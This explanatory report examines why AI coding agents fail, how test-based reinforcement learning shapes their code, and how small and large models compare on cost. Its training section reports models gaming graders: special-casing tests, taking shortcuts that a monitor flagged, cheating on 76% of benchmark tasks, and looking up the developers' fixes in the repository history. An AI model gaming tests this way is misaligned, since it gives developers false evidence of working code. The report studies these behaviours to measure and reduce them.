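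Together, these account for 22.6% of SWE-agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified. In five of these failures, the agent wrote exactly the same patch as the developers and then discarded it. All five patches passed the tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them.

Such clear losses are rare, however. The agent overwrote a partly correct fix in 97 of the 1,607 failures, and in only 30 of those (1.9% of all failures) was the earlier version identical or nearly identical to the developers' patch. Thrashing is far more common, with 266 cases, but it doesn't show that the agent ever had a correct solution. An agent that doesn't understand the bug and tries and discards three wrong fixes would also fit the definition.

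Coherence collapse becomes more common in longer runs. Among failures in which the agent had edited the right place, its share rose from 21.7% in the shortest quarter of runs to 63.7% in the longest. The increase comes almost entirely from thrashing, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to make three failed edits, so it is not clear evidence that agents forget earlier work. Agents were no more likely to overwrite a nearly correct fix in a long run than in a short one. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

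### Long inputs and earlier mistakes

The chained-step formula assumes that an agent is equally reliable at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested that assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of words with a number for each, then keeps a running total as the researchers name words one at a time. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair". A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make the later turns count as wrong.

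Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn but became less accurate as the conversation continued. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this was due to the growing amount of text or to the models imitating their own earlier mistakes. They rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the researchers put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but they still suffered from self-conditioning.

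Reasoning before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models that did this were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of the share of errors in their history. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because they worked out each turn without referring to their old answers. Most current coding agents use models that reason this way, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than the first results suggest.

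*ChainSWE* offers a comparison in real code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repaired short series of related bugs under three conditions:

| Starting code | Earlier conversation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' correct earlier fixes | None | 58.9% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes | None | 36.5% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes | Kept | 36.9% |

The large drop came from building on the agent's own code. Keeping a record of the earlier work, including its dead ends, made almost no difference. If old mistakes in the conversation had done serious harm, the last row should be clearly lower than the one above it. But the record may have helped in some ways and hurt in others, with the effects cancelling out. The series were also short, averaging three bugs each.

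Models do worse on very long inputs in some tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites LongCodeU, a 2025 test of nine models in which understanding of code got substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the models could accept at least 128,000. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026), Raju, Ji and colleagues gave two small models 64,000 tokens of code that included every file they needed to change. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7 of 100 bugs. GPT-5-nano fixed none, although it had fixed 31 of the same bugs when it worked as an agent.

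That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of length. The models had to write a complete patch in one attempt, with no tools, and many patches failed because they gave the wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. An agent avoids many of these errors by editing through a tool, and it can try again after an error. It also reads less at a time. In Raju and colleagues' tests, an agent's whole conversation usually stayed under 20,000–30,000 tokens.

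Old text in an agent's history may hurt some models a little, but it isn't the main reason they fail in ordinary runs. When Yang and colleagues hid all but the latest ten command outputs, success rates changed by −0.5 and +2.0 percentage points for two Qwen models, and by +3.5 and +6.2 for GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemma-4. The largest gain amounts to about seven tasks out of 115. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) similarly found that the method of trimming the history hardly changed what agents did when they had room for 128,000 tokens, though it mattered at much tighter limits, such as 32,000.

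### What the request leaves out

Sometimes the information a model needs isn't obvious from the codebase. In SWE-Bench Mobile, for example, agents left out feature flags, a mistake a new employee could also make.

*CodeScout* (2026) found that adding context to the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified improved results for three models in three harnesses, and helped most with models that were weaker at agent work. This shows that agents benefit from better requests, but it isn't a direct test of insider knowledge, because the extra context could also have helped by pointing the agent to code it would otherwise have had to find.

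Mehtiyev and Assunção's twelve unsolved tasks don't fit this explanation well. Two thirds of the bug reports for these tasks included code that reproduced the fault, compared with about a quarter of the reports for similar tasks that every agent solved. The researchers compared 90 features of the tasks, so this difference may be a coincidence, but the reports for the unsolved tasks didn't obviously lack information.

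RoadmapBench gives stronger evidence that missing requirements are only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues checked that the instructions stated every behaviour the tests required. They also had agents of different abilities attempt each upgrade, and fixed the task whenever an agent failed because an instruction was missing or ambiguous. The best model still completed only 39.1% of the upgrades.

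### Weaker models fail earlier

Xu and colleagues also examined why their thirteen models failed 3,603 subtasks. The causes changed with the model's ability. Seed 2.0 Pro, the weakest, produced code that would not build in 41% of its failures and left out required functionality in 31%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of failures were build errors and 33% were implementation errors, where the code built but behaved wrongly. Implementation errors made up 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures.

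These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't mean that Claude Opus 4.6 made many more implementation errors. Its completion score implies that it failed about 37% of the subtasks, and 58% of those failures were implementation errors, which is about 22% of all subtasks. The same calculation gives about 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are rough because the completion score gives some subtasks more weight, but the two models seem to have written code that behaves incorrectly about equally often. The main difference is that Claude Opus 4.6 had far fewer failures of other kinds. Its remaining failures are harder for a developer to notice because they don't cause compiler errors.

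Not all of these errors come from losing track of the codebase. Claude Opus 4.6's three largest groups of implementation errors were defects in the code itself, misunderstood requirements, and "wiring" errors, where the agent connected components incorrectly. Wiring errors fit that explanation well, but an agent can introduce a code defect in a single function that it has read in full.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the failures. It could identify build errors fairly reliably from the compiler's output. But to distinguish a misunderstood requirement from a coding slip, it had to infer why the agent wrote what it did, so the 58% total is more reliable than the breakdown within it.

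## Does training on tests teach models to satisfy the tests and nothing more?

Experiments show directly that training on tests alone can teach models to exploit the grader and to change more code than a fix needs. The claim that it also causes poor structure, such as duplicated code, is mostly an inference from what the tests don't check.

### How tests become a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. Developers then train it further for particular kinds of work. For coding, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

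*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building such tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models from real pull requests and their tests, much as SWE-bench does. When the agent finishes, the tests run, and the attempt earns a reward only if they pass. Unlike a benchmark score, the result is used to update the model.

In a common version of this training, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and four of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.5, so each passing attempt scores +0.5 and each failing one −0.5. If all eight pass, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if some solutions were much better than others.

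### Two patches with the same reward

Suppose a shop's program has this function, which takes 10% off orders over $100:

```python
def invoice_total(order):
    total = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in order.items)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The task is to add price quotes, which use the same discount and then add shipping. One attempt copies the block:

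```python
def quote_total(draft):
    total = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in draft.items)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total + draft.shipping
```

Another attempt moves the calculation into a function that invoices and quotes share:

```python
def discounted_total(items):
    total = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
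    return total

def invoice_total(order):
    return discounted_total(order.items)

def quote_total(draft):
    return discounted_total(draft.items) + draft.shipping
```

Both versions return a quote of $185 for $200 of goods and $5 shipping. They pass the same tests and earn the same reward. If the shop later raises the threshold to $150 and a programmer edits only `invoice_total`, the copied version will still discount a quote for $120 of goods, but the invoice will charge the full $120. No test from the original task can detect this, because the new threshold didn't exist yet.

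*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a real case in which a human's code and an agent's code passed the same tests, but when an agent made a further change to each, only the version built on the human's code passed. Such cases may not be typical, since Pan and colleagues found no penalty, on average, for building on agent code that worked.

The reward also does not depend on how much a patch changes. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put small bugs into working Python functions and asked models to repair them. One bug needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

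A reward that ignores code structure can still affect it. Suppose the model copies the block in half of its attempts and shares the calculation in the other half. Copying passes 90% of the time, while sharing passes 80%, because sharing also changes `invoice_total` and sometimes breaks it. The average reward is 0.85, so copying scores 0.05 above average and sharing 0.05 below. Training would favour copying, although no test checks for duplication. If copying failed more often than sharing, training would favour the shared function instead.

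### Code that fits only the tests

A patch can also pass the tests without solving the problem they represent. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such patches in training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model. Researchers had trained the model to imitate only runs whose patches passed the tests, so a wrong patch that passed became an example to copy.

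Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the correct fixes. In 19.4% of cases, the patch and the fix behaved differently on an input that the bug report described. Many differences were harmless, such as a different output order, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. A second AI reviewer was stricter. Both reviewers rejected 6.4% of the patches and at least one rejected 10.5%, but no person checked their verdicts.

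Only some of the wrong patches were fitted to the tests. One made an exception for exactly the case the test checked, but another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The same review method found fewer wrong patches in two other training sets (5.4% and 2.3%).

It isn't clear that a few bad examples do much harm. Rajan cites an experiment that compared training on sound tests with training on leaky ones, which accept some wrong answers. Performance on new problems differed by only 0.20 percentage points. However, the problems were short Python exercises, so the result may not apply to agents that work on whole projects.

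### Exploiting the grader

An agent exploits the grader when it passes without doing the task, for example by finding the answer instead of working it out. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a benchmark built to detect code that special-cases the tests. Such a benchmark encourages cheating more than ordinary work does, so the 76% figure isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work.

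The Qwen Team measured how training affects exploitation on three versions of SWE-bench. They trained one version of Qwen-Turbo on test results alone. For another, they added a monitor that reviewed each run and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts.

| Training | Runs with a flagged shortcut | Runs that passed the tests | Runs that passed without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 37.8% | 68.8% | 40.2% |
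| Tests and monitor | 1.3% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The model without the monitor scored better on the tests. But it passed a far smaller share of tasks without a flagged shortcut, and that share fell sharply late in training even though its overall pass rate could keep rising. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to exploit them. The monitored model's 60.5% also suggests that many of the tasks were within the model's ability.

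The measured improvement is probably somewhat too large, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts in training and counted them afterwards. Any shortcut it missed would appear as a clean pass. A flagged run might also have passed without the shortcut.

Wrong passes seem much rarer on some newer benchmarks. DeepSWE is a set of new repository tasks released in July 2026. Rajan's AI review judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from its public leaderboard to be wrong, counting ordinary mistakes as well as exploits.

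### Test rewards and larger edits

The clearest before-and-after evidence on code quality is about the size of edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to repair short programs in Python and Verilog, a language for designing chips. They trained each model once on correctness alone and once with a penalty for large edits.

The table shows how often each model passed the tests on its first attempt, and what share of those passing repairs changed no more lines than the reference fix. The shares are calculated from the study's results.

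| Model and language | Passed: before training | Correctness reward | With edit penalty | Small repairs among passes: before training | Correctness reward | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% | 80.5% | 79.1% | 63% | 43% | 86% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 70% | 53% | 90% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% | 47.9% | 52.6% | 74% | 39% | 71% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 64% | 12% | 99% |

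With the correctness reward, every model passed more often, but a smaller share of its repairs were small, possibly because training let the models solve harder problems that they could repair only by rewriting a lot of code. That might explain the result for the 3B model in Python, because its small repairs stayed at about 34% of all attempts. It can't explain the result for the 7B model in Verilog, which began to rewrite programs it could previously fix with a small edit. Its small repairs fell from 36.7% of all attempts to 8.5%.

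Ke and colleagues think the models learned to make large changes that might happen to be correct, instead of locating the bug. This makes sense for a short program, which a model can rewrite completely. An agent can't easily rewrite a whole repository, so the effect may be weaker there. In Goel and colleagues' study of whole repositories, the share of unneeded code in agents' patches was close to the share in developers' patches.

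A reward for passing tests also doesn't measure speed. In *RLPF* (2026), a model trained only for correctness wrote correct programs that were no faster than the baseline in 36.6% of cases. When the reward included speed, the share fell to 15.0%.

There is much less evidence that training on tests leads models to structure code poorly. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found none that measured whether exploiting tests during training causes poor code quality. To establish that link, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a test reward, then compare how the two versions structure large projects.

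### Rewards for more than passing

Adding edit size to the reward can produce smaller repairs without sacrificing correctness. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with this reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit, if the repair passes

reward = −0.2, if it fails

The excess edit is roughly the share of the function that the model changed beyond the necessary fix. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, and one with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than a failed repair. On kinds of bugs that the model hadn't seen in training, the average excess was 0.050 with this reward and 0.189 with a reward for correctness alone. The pass rate was 78.2% with this reward and 73.5% with the correctness reward.

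Penalizing large edits can also teach a model to do too little. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) multiplied a score for building and passing tests by a score for making a small edit. On code written by other models, this roughly halved the size of a 7B model's edits, and the model passed all the tests more often. But it returned the code unchanged in about 20% of tasks and often failed to update every use of a renamed identifier.

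The reward formula helps explain this. Leaving the old function alone scores about 0.6 if it still compiles and passes its old tests. A perfect edit scores 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but only about 0.43 if it changes twice as many characters and lines, so a model can score higher by making no edit than by making a correct but bulky one.

Rewards for quality itself are harder to design. Kadam describes a model that learned to write empty code or comments when its reward covered only quality, since an empty program has no visible flaws. The Qwen Team found that a model building web pages learned to write longer and longer code when an AI judge scored the source code and screenshots. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this, because extra code alone didn't make the page work better.

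Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models to pass tests while avoiding warnings from code-analysis programs. Each model, trained or untrained, made four attempts at each task, and a program chose one using public tests and the number of warnings. The trained models' solutions had about a third fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, but an AI judge's scores for readability and maintainability rose only slightly, from 4.48 to 4.51 out of 5 for one model and from 4.27 to 4.44 for the other.

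Some researchers instead reward the way an agent works. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) generates a list of criteria for each task, including which functions the agent should change and what kind of change to make. Such a list could distinguish the two discount patches if it included a shared function as a criterion.

Models can also learn useful skills from training that doesn't run the project's tests. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate successful runs on tasks such as finding every function that another function calls. Three of the four kinds of task needed no tests. The training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 25.4 percentage points.

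### Other explanations for poor code

Models may write poor code because they learned from poor code. Kadam cites a study that tested GitHub Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced security vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. Its early models had learned mainly by predicting public code, so rewards for passing tests are an unlikely cause of this behavior.

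Imitation of training data doesn't easily explain why agents' code is worse than typical public code. In *SlopCodeBench*, even hobby projects had much less structural erosion than the agents' programs. But those projects may be better than the average code in a model's training data.

Training may also reward answers that look complete. Companies train models on human preferences as well as on tests, and Kadam cites research in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from preference training. That research did not study code, but the additions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this explanation. They had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with very large edits. It found broad checks or fallbacks in 64.2% of them and extra features, such as more elaborate charts, in 23.6%.

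Rewarding models for passing tests could produce the same checks. Code that lacks a necessary check may fail a hidden test, while an unnecessary check rarely causes a failure, so adding more checks is safer. The presence of these checks therefore doesn't show which kind of training caused them.

The simplest explanation for the excess edits is that the prompts didn't ask models to limit their changes. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess edit across 50 model configurations fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

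But instructions can't explain all the differences between models. Even with the request, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had an excess of 0.159, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the request. Similarly, prompts for cleaner code reduced erosion in *SlopCodeBench* but usually didn't stop it from growing.

### Newer models often write cleaner code

If training on tests inevitably made code worse, quality should have declined as companies made more use of it. Zhu and colleagues' results show no such general decline. These are the excess edits for several model families without the request to preserve code, using versions with reasoning off or at its minimum:

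| Family | Older model | Middle model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 0.278 | 4: 0.151 | 4.6: 0.101 |
| GLM | 4.5: 0.188 | 5: 0.097 | 5.1: 0.109 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.310 | GPT-5: 0.397 | GPT-5.5: 0.299 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.201 | V3.1: 0.235 | V3.2: 0.275 |

Claude Sonnet's edits became much smaller, while DeepSeek's grew. The companies don't publish their full training methods, so the table can't show whether the improvement came despite test rewards, because of them, or from other rewards.

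In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, those that solved more programming-contest problems also tended to write code with fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.96. But the models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the correlation is weak evidence about differences among the strongest ones.

Training on tests may improve code structure indirectly, because a model that understands a program better can both pass more tests and make changes that suit the program better. Tests could also reward structure more directly if a task were long enough for an early shortcut to cause a failure later in the same run. That signal might be weak, since erosion hardly predicted failure at the next checkpoint in *SlopCodeBench*.

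## How do small, fast models compare with larger ones on multi-file work?

Small models solve fewer multi-file tasks than larger models from the same company, and they usually fall further behind as tasks get harder or grading gets stricter. The gap varies a lot. On the strictest measure in SlopCodeBench, one small model from February 2026 succeeded less than a third as often as the larger model from the same company. On a November 2026 test of multi-file changes, Anthropic's newest small model solved almost 90% as many tasks as its large one. Small models cost far less per attempt, but having a developer review the failures can cancel out that saving.

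### What makes a model small?

A small model has fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but a model of any size can answer faster if the user lowers its reasoning effort or the seller runs it on faster hardware. Products often combine these changes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) calls Spark "a smaller version" of GPT-5.3 Codex but gives no size for either model. Spark runs on special chips at over 1,000 tokens per second. It has a context window of 128,000 tokens, makes minimal edits by default, and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. If Spark does badly on a task, any of these differences could be the reason.

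Price is only a rough guide to a model's size, because it can fall for other reasons. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current tier, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, and the mid-priced Sol costs $2 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Sol's predecessor cost $4, and OpenAI attributes the cut to better caching and more efficient computing.

The price of a small model can also rise during a long task. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that Anthropic's small model costs the same as Luna up to 100,000 tokens but five times as much beyond that. Agents resend their growing history with every call, so work on many files is more likely to reach the higher price.

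### Two pairs of models on SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench*, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, includes two large models from OpenAI and a smaller version of each:

| | GPT-5.3 Codex | Spark | Ratio | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the core tests | 60.7% | 29.1% | 2.1 | 62.8% | 53.1% | 1.2 |
| Passed all tests for the checkpoint | 26.0% | 8.2% | 3.2 | 23.5% | 13.8% | 1.7 |
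| Passed those and all earlier tests | 11.2% | 3.1% | 3.6 | 10.7% | 5.1% | 2.1 |
| Minutes per checkpoint | 7.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Cost per checkpoint | $0.66 | $0.20 | 3.3 | $0.72 | $0.45 | 1.6 |

In both pairs, the ratio of the large model's score to the small model's grows as the standard gets stricter. This is partly because a small difference on each requirement becomes a large one when a model has to meet them all, as with FrontierCode's blockers.

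GPT-5.3 Codex's odds of success were about four times Spark's at all three standards, so Spark seems to be weaker overall rather than to have particular trouble with earlier requirements. GPT-5.4's odds were 1.5 times Mini's on the core tests and 2.2 times Mini's at the strictest standard. That increase is uncertain because the strict scores come from only 21 checkpoints for GPT-5.4 and 10 for Mini.

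The standard also determines which model is better value. Dividing each model's total bill by the number of checkpoints where it passed the core tests gives $0.65 for Spark and $1.09 for GPT-5.3 Codex. If all the earlier tests must pass too, a success costs $6.20 with Spark and $5.89 with Codex. Mini is likewise cheaper than GPT-5.4 by the first standard ($0.86 against $1.15) but more expensive by the second ($8.90 against $6.73).

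Spark's code was only slightly worse structured than its larger counterpart's, with erosion of 0.68 compared with 0.64. Mini's code was clearly worse structured than GPT-5.4's, with erosion of 0.66 compared with 0.51.

Spark did relatively better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of separate command-line tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports scores of 58.4% for Spark and 77.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex, so Codex scored only about 1.3 times as high.

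These four models date from early 2026, and at least one mid-priced model has since caught up on this benchmark. On Snorkel AI's SlopCodeBench leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol and the flagship GPT-6 Astra both have a strict score of 14.8% and an isolated score of 29.1% at medium effort. Sol cost $0.91 per checkpoint and Astra $1.33. The leaderboard has no results for GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, so it doesn't show whether the smallest models have also caught up.

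### Does the gap grow with the number of files?

Few controlled studies compare small and large models on multi-file work. A good one would give a large and a small model from the same family the same tasks in the same harness, then sort the results by how many files each task required. RoadmapBench sorted its results this way and found that Gemini's success fell faster than Claude's as the file count rose, but those models come from different companies.

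The closest substitute for a comparison on multi-file work is one that sorts tasks by difficulty. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) ran two models whose sizes are public, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion), on SWE-bench Verified with the same simple harness.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.7 |
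|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

On the hardest tasks, the small model solved 1 of 45 and the large model solved 16. Each model had only one attempt per task, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The gap also widens when measured as a ratio of odds, from about 2 on the easiest tasks to about 24 on the hardest. These results support the claim that small models have extra trouble with hard work much more strongly than the SlopCodeBench ratios do. They don't show that the number of files is the reason, since a one-file bug can also take hours.

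On small tasks, small models can do almost as well as larger ones. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gave models 21 short tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84% of its runs, the cheaper Terra in 78% and Luna in 73%. GLM 5.3 Flash beat the full GLM 5.3 by 83% to 79%, a difference of only two or three runs out of 63.

A cheaper model can also score higher on a larger set of tasks. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the right data among hundreds of files and write code to analyse it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53.8% of the 1,009 questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for the more expensive Opus 4.6. On 119 harder questions that required at least two data files and a longer program, Sonnet scored 42.9% and Opus 45.4%. Opus's lead there amounts to three questions, so it is weak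 evidence that larger models do better when a task involves several files. The agents also only had to read the files, whereas a software change may require consistent edits to all of them.

### Newer models on multi-file Kotlin tasks

The Kotlin Benchmark has more current results. Its 100 tasks, mostly bug fixes and refactoring in the programming language Kotlin, all require changes to several files. Thirty come from private repositories, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Each model had three attempts per task, usually at high reasoning effort, with a limit of 30 minutes. These are some of the results from 20 November 2026:

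| Model | Harness | Success | Cost per attempt | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 75.3% | $0.84 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 68.0% | $0.22 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Code | 66.0% | $0.10 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 70.7% | $3.13 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 70.0% | $0.55 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Codex | 54.3% | $0.02 | 3.0 |

Opus succeeded 1.14 times as often as Haiku, and Astra 1.3 times as often as Luna. Both ratios are much smaller than those between GPT-5.3 Codex and Spark on SlopCodeBench. Small models may have improved, but the Kotlin tasks are also less demanding in one respect, because each starts from a project's existing code rather than code the agent wrote earlier.

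Haiku was cheap, but it took as long as Opus because it needed more steps (33 versus 24) and used almost twice as many tokens. Sonnet was more successful than Haiku and more than twice as fast.

The time limit may have affected some comparisons. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Gemini 4 Argon by 62.7% to 55.0%, but Argon averaged 27.2 minutes per task, so it probably ran out of time on many of them. Argon could score higher than Flash with a longer limit.

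JetBrains, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent called Junie. *Introducing Developer Productivity AI Arena* lists it among the company's products. JetBrains therefore has an interest in how Junie ranks, though less obviously in how Opus compares with Haiku. The success rule in the Kotlin methodology mentions only tests that should go from failing to passing, so a patch that breaks something else might still count as a success.

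### The cost of an accepted task

Luna costs about one fortieth as much per attempt as Opus, but it fails more often, and somebody may have to review each failure. If a developer reviews every attempt and asks for another after each failure, the expected cost is:

cost per accepted task = (model cost + review cost) / success rate

A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, which is about 1.3 for Opus and 1.8 for Luna. Here are the results with free reviews and with reviews that cost $50, or half an hour of a developer's time at $100 an hour:

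| Model | Success | Model cost per attempt | Total with free review | Total with $50 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.3% | $0.02 | $0.04 | $92.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | $0.15 | $75.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | $1.12 | $67.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | $4.43 | $75.15 |

When the cost of review is included, Luna goes from cheapest to most expensive, and Opus goes from third cheapest to cheapest. Opus becomes cheaper than Luna once a review costs more than about $2.10, and cheaper than Haiku at about $5.15, which is only about three minutes of review at $100 an hour. Astra and Haiku end up so close that their order would reverse if Haiku's success rate were one percentage point higher.

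The formula includes the cost of having a person review failed patches as well as successful ones. If reliable tests reject every bad patch, the developer pays for only one review per task, and the totals become $50.04 for Luna, $50.15 for Haiku, $51.12 for Opus and $54.43 for Astra. The small models are cheapest again, although the differences are minor. A team with good tests therefore has much more reason to use a small model than a team that relies on people to find errors.

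The calculation also assumes that a model is as likely to succeed on a retry as it was on the first attempt. In practice, failures cluster on particular tasks. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, Claude Fable 5.1 failed five of 63 runs, and three of those failures were on the same task. If Haiku could always solve 66 of the Kotlin tasks and never the other 34, a developer who kept retrying one of the 34 would keep paying for reviews without ever getting a solution.

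Finally, the formula assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer missed one wrong patch in five, about 6% of the accepted patches from Opus would be faulty, compared with 14% from Luna. Having to repair those faults later would increase the larger model's advantage.

Waiting also costs money if the developer has nothing else to do. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) valued a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting accounted for over 80% of the estimated total cost at every setting they compared. A fast model can then save a lot of money, but Haiku took nine minutes on a Kotlin task, which would save almost nothing over Opus.

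### More thinking instead of a larger model

Higher reasoning effort can make up for some of the difference in size. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and the more expensive Opus 5 on 25 hard repository tasks. Sonnet solved 12 at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at extra high. Opus did not improve by a statistically detectable amount with more effort, but its cost per solved task rose from $0.75 at low to $3.62 at extra high.

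The sample is small, and the main planned comparison for Sonnet, between low and extra-high effort, was not statistically significant. But diminishing returns also appear in a larger set of bug repairs. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's Sol repaired 59.0% of the bugs at low effort, 65.9% at medium and 67.1% at high, so most of the gain came from the first increase.

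OpenAI's own figures suggest that a mid-priced model with enough effort can nearly match another company's recent flagship. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 68.8% at maximum effort on the repository benchmark DeepSWE, while Claude Fable 5's best score was 69.9%, at about five times the cost per task. OpenAI chose this comparison for a product launch, so it may not be typical.

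Extra effort can also raise a model's score without making it better at programming. Sun and colleagues found that the original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the human developers' fixes in the repository's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

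Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. The extra calls made the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

### Trying the small model first

Another approach is to let a small model try the task first and call the large one only if the small one fails. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with their two GLM models on 466 of the SWE-bench tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash had up to two hours per task. If its patch failed the tests or it ran out of time, GLM-4.7 started again from the original code.

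This reduced computing time by 16.4%, from 2,585 to 2,160 GPU-hours, and by about a third on the easiest tasks. A perfect system for sending hard tasks straight to the large model would have saved 17.9% overall. But the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6.

The rise in success rate from 71.2% to 73.4% doesn't show that the combination is better at programming, because the simulation used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to call the large model. The combination was therefore credited with every task that GLM-4.7 could solve alone, plus any that only the small model solved. Developers rarely have such complete tests before they start. With weaker tests, some of the small model's wrong solutions would pass, and those tasks would never reach the large model.

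Sun and colleagues applied the same idea within one model. They started each task at the lowest effort level and repeated it at the highest only if the result failed a check. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, this cut the median cost by 15.5% compared with always using the highest effort. Their method also depends on a reliable outside check. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than random choice.

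Retrying a small model instead of using a larger one works well only if the small model has a reasonable chance of success. GLM-4.7-Flash solved one of the 45 hardest tasks. Even if retries were independent, a model with that success rate would need about 31 attempts for a 50% chance of solving a task.

### A large model that plans and a small one that edits

A large model can also write the plan and leave the edits to a small one. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested this by varying the size of the planner while keeping the coding model the same. Small coders generally did better with plans from larger models, although the trend was weaker in the Qwen3 family, whose small models already wrote fairly good plans. The study used self-contained programming problems, so the planner never had to work out which files in a project needed to change.

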